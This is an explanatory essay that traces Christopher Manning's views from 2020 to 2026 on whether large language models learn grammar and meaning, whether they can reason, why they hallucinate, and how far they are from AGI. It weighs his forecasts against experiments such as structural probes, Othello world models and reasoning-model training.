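# Christopher Manning on what large language models can do, how well they reason, and how far away AGI is

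## To 2020: why GPT-3 did not look like a path to AGI

Christopher Manning is a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford University who has worked since the early 1990s on getting computers to learn human language from data. He grew up in Australia, earned his doctorate at Stanford in 1994, and taught at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Sydney before returning to Stanford in 1999. He later co-founded its Institute for Human-Centered AI and directed the Stanford AI Lab from 2018 to 2025. In Stanford's *The linguist who lay the foundation for generative AI* (2024), his colleague Dan Jurafsky calls him possibly the most influential figure in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. BayLearn, a machine-learning conference, also lists Manning as a general partner at the investment firm AIX Ventures. AIX helped fund the start-up Moonlake's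 $28 million seed round, according to Enterprise AI World's *Moonlake AI Emerges from Stealth with $28M Seed to Support Vibe Coding*. In *Moonlake*, a 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast, the host introduced Manning as one of the company's two leads. Moonlake builds interactive simulated worlds on the premise that AI needs structure as well as scale, so Manning has a commercial interest in his argument that scale is not enough.

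Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that learn to predict words from very large amounts of text and are then used for many other tasks. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 made it reasonable to ask whether an LLM might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general abilities of a human. Manning's answer that year was no. He had good evidence that neural networks learn grammar from raw text, but he had suspected for several years that they could not reason with what they learned.

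### Predicting words

A language model, in the technical sense, assigns probabilities to sequences of words. It can do so one word at a time, because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of each word given the words before it:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Older models estimated these terms by counting short sequences of words in a collection of text. A neural model computes them with a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the network receives a stretch of real text and outputs a probability for every word that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to slightly raise the probability of the word that did come next. In practice, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three-quarters of an English word. Nobody has to label the data,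 because the correct answer is already in the text.

This first and largest stage is called pretraining. Google pretrained BERT, released in 2018, on a few billion words by having it fill in gaps in sentences rather than predict the next word. A developer who wanted BERT to answer questions then trained it further on labeled questions and answers. This step, called fine-tuning, produced a separate model for each task. GPT-3 often made fine-tuning unnecessary. A user could type in a few English sentences with their Spanish translations and add one more English sentence, and the model would continue with its translation. This is called few-shot prompting, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

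Both models are transformers, networks in which the representation of each word draws on those of other words through a mechanism called attention. In 2015 Manning and his student Minh-Thang Luong proposed a form of attention that scores the relevance of one word vector g to another, h, as hᵀWg, where W is a matrix that the network learns. Transformers use nearly the same calculation but split W into two smaller matrices to save parameters.

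### Grammar from text alone

When Manning was a student, linguistics was dominated by Noam Chomsky, who held that children cannot learn a language from data alone and must rely on innate machinery. Manning found this hard to believe because language evolved so recently. A network that learned grammar from raw text would show that the text contains enough information to learn it, though this would not settle how children learn, since they hear far less language than the network reads.

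In the Stanford NLP Group's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Manning's student John Hewitt uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food" to explain what there is to learn about syntax. The words "the store was out of food" appear consecutively, but the chef is the one who has no food. Linguists represent this with a parse tree, which connects "was" directly to "chef" and only indirectly to "store". A model that tracks the tree will better predict how the story continues.

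BERT contains no trees. It holds a vector of roughly a thousand numbers for each word in a sentence. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether the tree is nevertheless present in the geometry of those vectors. The distance between two words in a tree is the number of edges on the path between them. Their hypothesis was that a single matrix B, the same for every sentence, transforms the vectors so that squared distances match tree distances:

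‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ(B(hᵢ − hⱼ)) ≈ d(wᵢ, wⱼ)

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors of words i and j, and d is their distance in the tree. Hewitt and Manning left the network's weights unchanged and fitted only B, using newspaper sentences that human annotators had parsed. They chose B to minimize the average gap between the two sides over all pairs of words. They then joined the words of each new sentence into the tree with the smallest total distance and counted how many edges matched the human parse.

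On the larger version of BERT, 82.5% did. Linking each word to its neighbor got 48.9%. The best baseline, at 59.8%, was a network layer with random, untrained weights on top of the word vectors of ELMo, an earlier model. The trained ELMo reached 77.0%, and that gap of about 17 points is the fairest measure of what training contributed. The grammar was also compact, since letting B use more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further gain.

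Hewitt cautions that a probe of this kind shows only that the tree can be extracted from the vectors, not that BERT uses it to predict words. A simplified parser with an equally small matrix, trained in the standard way, later recovered 11.1 points more of the English tree from a multilingual BERT than the distance probe did. That result strengthens the evidence that the vectors contain the grammar, though it weakens the case for the probe's particular geometry. Manning's conclusion that a large enough network discovers hierarchical structure from text alone has a sound basis.

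### Knowledge without reasoning

In a 2018 talk, *A Neural Network Model That Can Reason*, Manning said that deep learning had triumphed at perception but "still struggles in providing a model for inference". He returned to the problem in a lecture at the Simons Institute, a center for theoretical computer science in Berkeley, on whether networks that hold a great deal of knowledge can also reason with it. The lecture dates from 2019 or soon after, judging by its outline on Class Central, a directory of online courses, where the newest systems are GPT-2 and Manning's own Neural State Machine, both from 2019. In the lecture, he praised the new models' fluency and then discussed their elementary errors of understanding. He used a definition of reasoning from the machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou, who described it as manipulating knowledge one already has to answer a new question.

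The models of the time did poorly by that definition. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, could compare two people's ages only if the ages fell in the usual human range, which suggests it had learned facts about typical people but no general notion of "older than". *Can Pretrained Language Models (Yet) Reason Deductively?* (2022) found that models did not reliably apply logical rules they had learned, and that small changes in wording caused errors.

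Manning's remedy was to build the steps of reasoning into the network. *Learning by Abstraction* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) presented the Neural State Machine, which answers questions about photographs, such as "What color is the book on the table?"

The system first turns the photograph into a graph. Each object becomes a node, with probabilities attached for what it is, its color, its material and so on. Each relation, such as "on", becomes an edge. This graph serves as a world model, an internal representation of the scene from which the system can work out answers. A second component converts the question into a series of instructions in the same vocabulary of concepts, in effect: find the table, follow "on" to the book, read off the color. The machine then spreads its attention evenly over all the objects and shifts it at every step according to the current instruction:

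pᵢ₊₁ = r · pʳ + (1 − r) · pˢ

In this formula, pᵢ₊₁ is the new distribution of attention over the objects. The term pˢ favors objects whose own properties match the instruction, while pʳ moves attention along edges whose relation matches it. The weight r, between 0 and 1, measures how much the instruction concerns a relation. After eight steps, a classifier chooses an answer based on what the machine is attending to. Every operation is differentiable, so the reasoning part can learn from questions and answers without anyone specifying the steps.

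Hudson and Manning tested the Neural State Machine on GQA, their own set of multi-step questions about real images. It answered 63.17% correctly, compared with 60.34% for the next-best single model trained on the same terms and 89.3% for people. The tests of generalization were more informative. When they removed every question about food or animals from training and then asked only about those subjects, the Neural State Machine scored 40.24% and its predecessor from the same group scored 31.12%. The part that recognizes objects had still seen food and animals, so only the reasoning about them was new. On questions with unfamiliar phrasing, the two models scored 55.72% and 47.27%, respectively.

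These advantages were real but did not last. The runner-up on GQA was a transformer pretrained on images and text, with no component designed for reasoning. In 2021 a stronger model of the same general type, Microsoft's VinVL, reached 64.65%.

Manning had seen this happen before with machine translation. For much of 2010 to 2014, he and many others tried to improve it by building in grammar, with modest gains for a few language pairs such as English and Chinese. Then researchers at Google came close to the best existing systems on their first attempt, using large networks with no built-in grammar. The Gradient's *NLP's generalization problem, and how researchers are tackling it* recounts a debate in which Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, called built-in structure a "necessary evil", while Manning held that networks need it to learn from less data and to reason at a higher level.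 The Neural State Machine supports his claim about learning from less data, but gives little support to the idea that networks cannot reason without built-in structure.

### The interview with Andrew Ng

When GPT-3 appeared, Manning therefore respected what networks learn from text and was committed to something more structured. In 2020 Andrew Ng, who had run the Stanford AI Lab before him, asked him how long models would keep growing.

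Manning answered that nearly all the progress since BERT had come from more computation. Ng likes to say that AI is the new electricity, and Manning reversed the phrase to say that electricity was the new AI. He did not think the trend could "continue much further", because the field was running out of text and computers. Ng objected that computation had grown far more than data, so perhaps there was enough text and the field lacked only faster machines. Manning conceded that models would improve even without new text if engineers could deliver a thousand times more computing power, and that this would probably happen, but he still did not believe it was the path to artificial intelligence.

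Ng then mentioned a friend of theirs who thought scale might be the path to AGI. Manning could see why. For a decade, AI had meant narrow systems, such as those that recommended films or recognized objects. GPT-3 would attempt almost anything after a couple of examples, including linguistic exercises such as turning a sentence into a question or a relative clause. In that sense it offered "a vision of general intelligence". But Manning denied that it led to AGI, which he understood as a flexible agent like a human being, and he gave three reasons.

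One of Manning's reasons was that GPT-3 had needed massively more language than a small child hears before becoming competent in a language. In the Stanford University profile four years later, he estimated that a child hears perhaps 50 million words. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, or some 225 billion words, about 4,500 times as much. The comparison somewhat overstates GPT-3's inefficiency, because a child also sees, touches and gets answers, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. But even after a generous allowance for these advantages, a child learns far more from a sentence than GPT-3 did.

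He also said, correctly, that GPT-3 was "no longer learning at all". Its weights were fixed after training, and it kept nothing a user taught it in a prompt once the prompt was gone.

His last reason was that GPT-3 performed its many tasks by "pattern matching to something it saw somewhere along the line". He thought meta-learning, in which systems learn how to learn new tasks, was closer to the intelligence researchers should be looking for.

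How strongly these reasons count against GPT-3 depends on what AGI means. Manning cares about how flexibly a system learns, a view he later made into an explicit definition of intelligence, and by that standard the first two reasons count directly against GPT-3. Someone who defines AGI by the tasks a system can perform may not care how much text it was trained on. Under that definition, the first two reasons bear only on cost and convenience, and the case against GPT-3 depends on the pattern-matching claim, because a system that could only match old patterns would fail at new tasks too.

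### Was it only pattern matching?

Some evidence against that claim was already in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. Given a few examples, the model solved about 80% of three-digit additions. OpenAI's researchers searched the training text for 2,000 such sums and found only 17, so the model could not have looked up most of its answers. When it was wrong, it had often failed to carry a one, which looks like a mistake in calculation.

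Later experiments on few-shot prompting, also called in-context learning, gave mixed evidence. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-3, on prompts in which they had replaced the example answers with random ones. Accuracy barely fell. The examples had mostly served to indicate the kind of question and answer, and the skill itself came from pretraining, which is close to what Manning said.

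A year later, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google instead reversed the answers consistently, labeling cheerful sentences negative and gloomy ones positive. Small models kept answering as they had learned to in pretraining, but the largest models learned the new rule from the prompt and followed it.

Shivam Garg and colleagues at Stanford went further by removing language. They trained a small transformer on lists of inputs and outputs, each list generated by a different random linear function of 20 variables. Then they froze the weights and showed it examples from a new function. Its predictions came close to those of least squares, the textbook method for the problem. Retrieval cannot account for this, because that function had never occurred in training. The network had learned a procedure for a whole family of functions, which it applied to whatever examples it received.

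Manning distinguished GPT-3 from meta-learning too sharply. OpenAI's researchers had used the word "meta-learning" for what GPT-3 did, and left open whether the model learns a task from the examples or recognizes one it already knows. Models turned out to do both, with larger models relying more on learning. By 2022 Manning was writing that large pretrained models showed the "first inklings" of a more general form of AI.

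### How much further scaling went

The forecast about scale is easier to check because OpenAI published the size of GPT-3's training run, and Manning later showed the figures for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 405 billion | 2.3 |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 15.6 trillion | 52 |
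| Training operations | 3.14 × 10²³ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 121 |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.7 | 38.5 | 22 |

Training a transformer takes about six operations per parameter per token, so 2.3 times as many parameters and 52 times as many tokens require roughly 120 times as much computation. Nearly all the growth in computation therefore came from text, one of the two resources that Manning thought were running out. Part of the reason is that GPT-3 was trained on too little text for its size. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that, for a given amount of computation, a smaller model trained on much more text performs better, and developers then sought more text.

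Manning's forecast that scaling could bring little further progress was clearly wrong. Within four years of GPT-3, a model that was not even the largest of its day used 121 times as much training computation. The forecast does hold if it is read as saying only that growth could not continue at the pace of 2018 to 2020. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-3 used about 600 times the training computation of the larger BERT, and that increase took less than two years. (Manning, speaking loosely, had talked of models 10,000 or 100,000 times bigger.)

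The same figures strengthen his complaint that models need far more data than children do. Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens are around 230,000 times his figure of 50 million words for a child, up from 4,500 times for GPT-3.

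## 2022 to 2023: what language models understand, and the surprise of ChatGPT

A model could need thousands of times more text than a child and still end up understanding it. Manning (2022) considered that possibility in *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, published in the spring 2022 issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, some months before ChatGPT appeared. By then, language models often matched the average person on fixed tasks such as answering questions about a passage. Manning asked whether they understood any of the text or were only elaborate systems for rewriting it.

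### Meaning as a network of connections

In the usual theory of meaning in linguistics and philosophy, which is based on reference, the meaning of "horse" is the set of horses, and the meaning of a sentence is the set of situations it describes. Researchers who build language models have mostly treated a word's meaning as a description of the contexts in which it appears. Critics object that such a description records only how people arrange words and leaves out meaning.

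Manning proposed that understanding a word means understanding its connections to other things, which may be objects in the world or other words. The more of these connections someone understands, the better they grasp the word's meaning, and even a few give them a partial grasp.

His example was the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. A person who has held one has a reasonable idea of what the word means, and a richer one after hearing it played. Someone who has never seen, touched or heard one, but is told that it is like a traditional Indian oboe, can connect the word to India, reed instruments and music. They can make more connections if they also learn that it has holes like a recorder's, several reeds and a flared end.

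The last case is the closest to a language model's. The person has read only two sentences from a novel by Anuradha Roy, in which shehnai players sit at the entrance to a house before a wedding, and a man who dislikes their wailing puts up with it to satisfy the groom's family. This reader knows less about the instrument in some ways, but has learned that it is a kind of pipe and that a conventional wedding calls for one. Someone who has only held a shehnai may not know about the weddings. The two people's partial meanings overlap, but each includes something the other lacks, so text can supply things that sight and touch do not.

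Manning wrote that, by this definition, "there can be no doubt that pretrained language models learn meanings". He added that these meanings are often very incomplete and that models need other kinds of sensory data. His conclusion follows easily from the definition, which his opponents reject.

### The octopus and the bear

The critics he cited were Emily Bender of the University of Washington and Alexander Koller of Saarland University. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives. Form is the observable part of language, such as sounds or marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation:

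M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, and I is the set of communicative intents, or what speakers want to get across. Each pair (e, i) in M joins an expression to an intent that it can evoke, and understanding means getting from e to i. Someone who says "Open the window!" has an intent that concerns an actual window. Text contains only the expressions, so in their view no amount of it is enough to work out the intents.

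They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus gets by with praise that B has used before. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are. When Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

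In another thought experiment, Bender and Koller remove the need for inventiveness. They imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but without any sample inputs or outputs, and then asking it to run a program. They readily admit that this test is unfair, but their point is that it is unfair because the code alone does not include information on how to execute it.

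Manning answered briefly in the essay that meaning is not all or nothing, and he expanded on this two years later. In *Meaning and Intelligence in Language Models*, the slides for a conference talk, Manning (2024) pointed out that if meaning depended on a connection to the world, a model trained on text and images would capture the meaning of "horse", but a model trained on text alone would not. He saw no reason to privilege sight in this way, since everything ends up as electrical signals in the brain. He preferred the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's use theory of meaning, which holds that understanding a word means appreciating which uses of it are appropriate in a context, whether that context is a scene, a conversation or a text.

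This improves on the essay. Any database could store a description of the contexts in which a word has appeared, but judging whether a new use is appropriate is an ability that researchers can test.

Bender and Koller had anticipated the appeal to Wittgenstein. They wrote that by "use" he meant what people do with language in the real world to convey their intents, not how words are distributed in text. They also cited studies finding that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and that toddlers picked up new words from an adult attending to the same object but not from a speaker behind a screen. *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023), a New York Magazine profile of Bender, describes a July 2022 panel at which Manning countered that children's learning is "self-supervised", like a language model's. The studies support Bender on how children learn, but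 they don't establish that a language model, a very different learner with vastly more text, must learn the same way.

The two sides are closer than they appear in the profile. Weil describes Manning as believing that language need not refer to anything outside itself, but in his essay Manning counts objects among the things that words connect to. In January 2023, in an interview with van den Beukel (2023), *Honorary doctor Chris Manning*, he predicted that computers would eventually understand language fully, but only after connecting with the world much more actively. He was unsure whether a computer without emotions could ever truly understand despair. Bender and Koller accept that BERT has probably learned something about meaning, and that a model could learn more from images or other data about the world.

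Both positions have gaps. Manning does not explain which connections count or how many amount to understanding. A thesaurus stores a dense network of connections between words without understanding any of them. When Weil asked him how he defines meaning, he replied, "Honestly, I think that's difficult."

Bender and Koller leave it unclear what would prove them wrong. They discuss translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples. They write that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their thesis, but they would then conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks, but this does not refute the thesis either, because developers also train them on images and on human ratings of their answers.

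Even plain text is a doubtful case. Public code includes unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs. Bender and Koller accept that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but they insist that a human developer would have to equip it to identify and interpret them.

An experiment by Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, counts against that condition. They trained a standard transformer on 500,000 short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Five pairs of grids preceded each program, each pair showing the grid before and after the program ran. The model received all this as one stream of tokens, with nothing built in to interpret the pairs. Given new pairs, it wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

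Jin and Rinard also trained a small classifier to identify the robot's situation partway through a program from the model's internal activity. It reached about 82% accuracy, although these intermediate situations never appeared in the model's training text. To test whether the classifier had worked them out itself from a stored list of commands, they trained new classifiers to identify the situations that would have resulted if the commands had meant something else. These did worse, so the model had learned some of what the commands do. A model might still learn nothing about meaning from text with no trace of its effects on the world, but real training text includes what people write about the results of their actions.

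### Two forecasts

Manning ended his essay by forecasting that, within ten years, large pretrained models would offer the public "first glimpses of a more general form of artificial intelligence". He added that they would probably remain limited, "lacking a human-level ability for careful logical or causal reasoning".

The first forecast came true within the year, when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Manning had also expected a few expensive models to take over most information processing, with users adapting them to each task through plain-language instructions, and this is roughly what happened. The second forecast has looked less accurate, at least for logic, since reasoning models arrived in 2024.

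### ChatGPT and John's mortgage

In *The future of computational linguistics*, a May 5, 2023 episode of Stanford Engineering's podcast The Future of Everything, host Russ Altman asked Manning whether ChatGPT was a shocking surprise or the predictable result of decades of research. "It was a shocking surprise," Manning answered, though he could trace every component to earlier work. Until about 2017, he said, researchers had valued language models for low-level jobs, such as picking the most likely words in speech recognition, and no one had seen them as the way to language understanding.

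Manning was most struck that the newest models seemed to keep track of a scenario and reason about it. In his example, John knows some facts about his mortgage and is afraid to tell his wife because they will worry her, but he tells a friend. The model has to work out what the friend should do on meeting John's wife and what concerns she will have. To answer well, it must keep track of what each of the three people knows and recognize that the friend should be careful about mentioning the mortgage. Manning thought models could reason about such situations as a human could, and he saw this as the beginnings of a world model.

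Later in the same interview, he said that current models "still have very poor world models". He also called LLMs the best computational models of the world that anyone had, but the best available can still be poor. He was comparing them with how people plan. For example, he said that before asking his department chair for another leave, he would imagine the chair recalling that he had been on leave two years earlier, and would prepare a good explanation.

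The mortgage story is weak evidence, though, because fiction is full of secrets kept from spouses. A model might answer correctly by tracking who knows what, or by following the usual plot. To tell which it is doing, researchers need a world simple enough that they know its true state at every moment.

### World models found and missing

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million games of Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them. Each game was a list of squares recording random legal moves, and the training data included neither the board nor the rules. After training, the network's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memory cannot explain this, because the error rate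 was still only 0.02% when they removed from training all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained a classifier to read from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. At the best layer it was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the same layer of an untrained network. As Hewitt warned about his grammar probe, this shows only that the information is present, and not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activity, x, in small steps until the classifier read a board B′ with one square changed:

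x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the classifier's reading of the board, L measures how far that reading is from B′, and α sets the size of the step. If the network relied on this internal board, its predicted moves should change to those that are legal on B′. They did, averaging 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the unedited predictions. The edit worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that the network encodes the board in a simpler form, as "mine" and "yours" for the player whose turn it is, instead of black and white.

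This is strong evidence that predicting a sequence can produce a world model that the network uses. It leaves open whether the network can use that model for anything else, which is what Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested with planets. They trained a transformer on 10 million sequences of simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Then they fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. This should be easy for a system that has discovered Newton's law, because the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them:

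F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described the transformer's predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which leaves out distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law in all five samples, so the task was feasible.

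They also ran a small test on three LLMs: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 moments and the size of the force at 10 of them, and had to fill in the other 440 forces. Most of the results were poor. The prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, so the poor results show a failure to recognize Newton's law in data, not ignorance of it.

Vafa and colleagues also studied Othello, and their results help reconcile the two experiments. They took networks that had learned the game and fine-tuned them to reproduce the whole board. Even when a network got some squares wrong, its board often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had learned about as much of the board as their training task required. What they had learned still helped with a new task, judging whether black or white had more discs. A transformer pretrained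 on Othello games reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights.

So "missing" is too strong a word for Othello, though it fits the orbits. Prediction gives a network a partial model of its world, and the gaps appear when it has to do something new. Manning said something close to this in 2023. He also called maintaining world models an open problem, and it was still one in September 2026. *World Agent* (2026) tested eight models on keeping a simulated world running, which meant coordinating events and carrying their consequences forward. Scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world, and every model was weakest at checking causal relations. The causal part of Manning's second forecast has therefore been more accurate than the logical part.

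### Why models make things up

When Altman asked what ChatGPT did badly, Manning began with hallucination, the usual word for a model making up fluent, confident statements. He thought this was a bad term and traced the problem to the training objective, which rewards the most likely continuation of a text. A model that has learned the relevant facts will mostly give them, but otherwise it will produce something plausible in the same confident tone. Manning suggested that a model writing Altman's biography might start from "Stanford professor" and add a doctorate from MIT and a first job at Columbia, details that Altman said were false.

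Yet Manning said that if you show ChatGPT or GPT-4 something it has just written and ask how sure it is, it is "actually pretty good at answering that". He inferred that the network's probabilities separate well-supported statements from invented ones, but that the model does not use this information while writing. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 supports his inference about the probabilities. On multiple-choice exam questions, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, although the later training that made it a better assistant weakened the match.

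Manning blamed the models' errors on their architecture. A transformer passes the text through its layers, produces a word, adds it to the text and repeats, and nothing makes it check a claim before producing it. He wanted "reflective" models, in which output feeds back into the network. He expected engineers to reduce the errors by refining existing systems, but thought a solution needed "more profound architectural advances".

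In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech agree with Manning that hallucinations originate in pretraining, but argue that they persist because of how developers grade models. Pretraining produces errors because some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. They calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Most benchmarks then give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

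They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. The expected score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model scores highest by answering only when it is more than 75% sure.

Figures that OpenAI published with the paper in September 2025 show how much abstaining can reduce errors. On SimpleQA, a deliberately hard set of short factual questions, its o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Error rates are much lower in ordinary use. On a sample of real ChatGPT prompts in August 2025, OpenAI found factual errors in 4.8% of answers from GPT-5 with reasoning turned on, compared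 with 22% for the older o3.

Manning was right that hallucination begins with the training objective and that refinement would reduce it. His claim that a solution needs a new architecture looks weaker, because changing how models are graded doesn't require one. But the new grading can only work if a model has some measure of its own uncertainty, which he had noticed in 2023.

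## 2024 to 2026: reasoning models, world models and the breakthroughs still needed

A model that admitted ignorance at the right moments would be more reliable, but not necessarily more intelligent in Manning's sense. In *Large Language Models in 2025*, the slides for a Stanford keynote that February, Manning (2025) warned that people confuse being knowledgeable with being intelligent. He also questioned whether being able to do tasks amounts to intelligence.

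Manning's own definition of intelligence, which he dates to 2020, is the ability to learn many different techniques and use those that suit the context to solve problems and reach goals in an uncertain, changing world. He contrasted this with a common definition of AGI, the ability to perform most cognitive or economically valuable tasks at least as well as the average person.

A system can meet one definition of AGI and not the other. Suppose a company trains a model on examples of every common office job and then freezes its weights. The model might do most of those jobs as well as the average worker, which would make it AGI by the task-based definition. But it would do badly by Manning's if it couldn't handle a new tax law or an unfamiliar program until the company retrained it. A bright ten-year-old is the reverse case, since she can't do most paid work as well as an adult but can learn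 a new game in an afternoon.

In his October 2024 slides, Manning put his definition beside an older one from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter also wrote theirs as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V is the total reward that agent π can expect in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that generates that environment, so simple environments count for more. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it has to learn in order to score well. Manning explicitly requires learning too, but he gives no scale or threshold, so his definition shows what would make a system more intelligent but not how intelligent it must be to count as AGI.

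### Books, towns and palindromes

In May 2024 Manning discussed reasoning in the TWIML AI Podcast episode *Language Understanding and LLMs with Christopher Manning*. According to a summary of the episode in One Cerebral's *Understanding LLMs*, he thought LLMs were more generally intelligent than earlier, narrow AI, but that their apparent reasoning was often sophisticated pattern matching, which could fail badly when the context changed.

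One problem in his slides is to find how many copies of a book a publisher must sell to make a profit, if the book costs $1,000 to produce plus $8 per copy and sells for $20. Each sale contributes $12 toward the $1,000, and 1,000/12 is 83.33, so the answer is 84. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a model from March 2022, answered 1,250.

When the prompt ended with "Let's work step by step", the same model did much better, though its reasoning was unsound. It correctly gave the cost of one book as $1,008 and of two as $1,016, but then wrote the cost of n books as 1,008 + 8n instead of 1,000 + 8n. It later got a sign wrong, then replaced 1,008 with 1,000 without explanation. The replacement happened to cancel the first mistake, and the model concluded that n must be greater than 83.33. Solving its own equation correctly would have given n greater than 84, or at least 85 books.

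Manning's other puzzle is about distances. Twi is 12 km from Wallup and 18 km from Gollis. Wallup and Gollis are therefore 6 km apart if they lie in the same direction from Twi, 30 km apart if they lie in opposite directions, and otherwise somewhere in between. Manning then adds that Ansel is 5 km from Gollis, which puts Ansel between 1 km and 35 km from Wallup.

The slides show maps for this puzzle but no model's answers, so they are not evidence that models failed it. The puzzle is also a weak test of understanding with these numbers, because someone who had memorized "subtract for the minimum" would get the correct answer, 18 − 12 − 5 = 1. If Ansel were 10 km from Gollis, that rule would give −4, while anyone picturing the map would see that Ansel and Wallup could be in the same place.

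Pattern matching may also deserve more credit than Manning gave it. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most or all of the content words in texts with nonsense and found that LLMs could still turn "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". They conclude that pattern matching is an ingredient of real intelligence, not an alternative to it. Their result shows how much meaning a model can recover from structure, but not whether it can carry out a long argument without mistakes.

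Manning turned to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. The task was to find two three-digit palindromes, numbers that read the same in both directions, whose sum is a four-digit palindrome. R1 generated hundreds of lines, including a failed attempt, 212 + 909 = 1121, and a note that 1121 isn't a palindrome. It eventually produced 202 + 909 = 1111 and 232 + 989 = 1221, and its answer gave 1111 and 1221 as the only possible sums.

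It was right. If the two numbers have the digits aba and cdc, their sum is:

101(a + c) + 10(b + d)

The sum is less than 2,000, so it must begin and end with 1, which means a + c must equal 11. The sum is then 1,111 + 10(b + d), which is a palindrome only when b + d is 0 or 11. Unlike text-davinci-002, R1 caught its own error and reached a correct general result.

### Were reasoning models the feedback he wanted?

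In 2023 Manning wanted "reflective" models, whose output would feed back into the network, and he expected this to take a new architecture. In December 2024 he helped organize a workshop that asked whether System 2 (slow, deliberate) reasoning needs a new mechanism or could emerge from a different training method. DeepSeek's R1 was strong evidence that a different training method could produce it.

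DeepSeek kept the transformer and changed how it learned. For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers, and a program gave each answer a reward r, mainly for being correct. The training procedure then compared each reward with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training made the words of that answer more likely when A was positive and less likely when A was negative. DeepSeek reported in its R1 paper that this training raised the score of an experimental version, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Nobody had given R1-Zero worked examples of how to check an answer, but checking became more common because it led to correct answers.

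Reasoning models therefore do much of what Manning wanted, but they can return very little information from the top layer to the bottom at each step. Llama 3.1 405B passes a vector of 16,384 numbers through 126 layers for each token. Only the chosen token returns to the bottom layer, and because it is one of about 128,000, it carries at most 17 bits. Later steps can also use the vectors from earlier ones, but each layer has access only to what the layer below it computed, so the model has to write down a conclusion from its top layer before it can reconsider it.

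Manning has kept looking for other designs. In an abstract for BayLearn, he argued that the need for systematic generalization, which means reliably combining known parts in new ways, justifies research on universal transformers. These run text through the same layers repeatedly, feeding the output of each pass into the next. This is closer to the feedback he described in 2023, although reasoning models have improved a lot without it.

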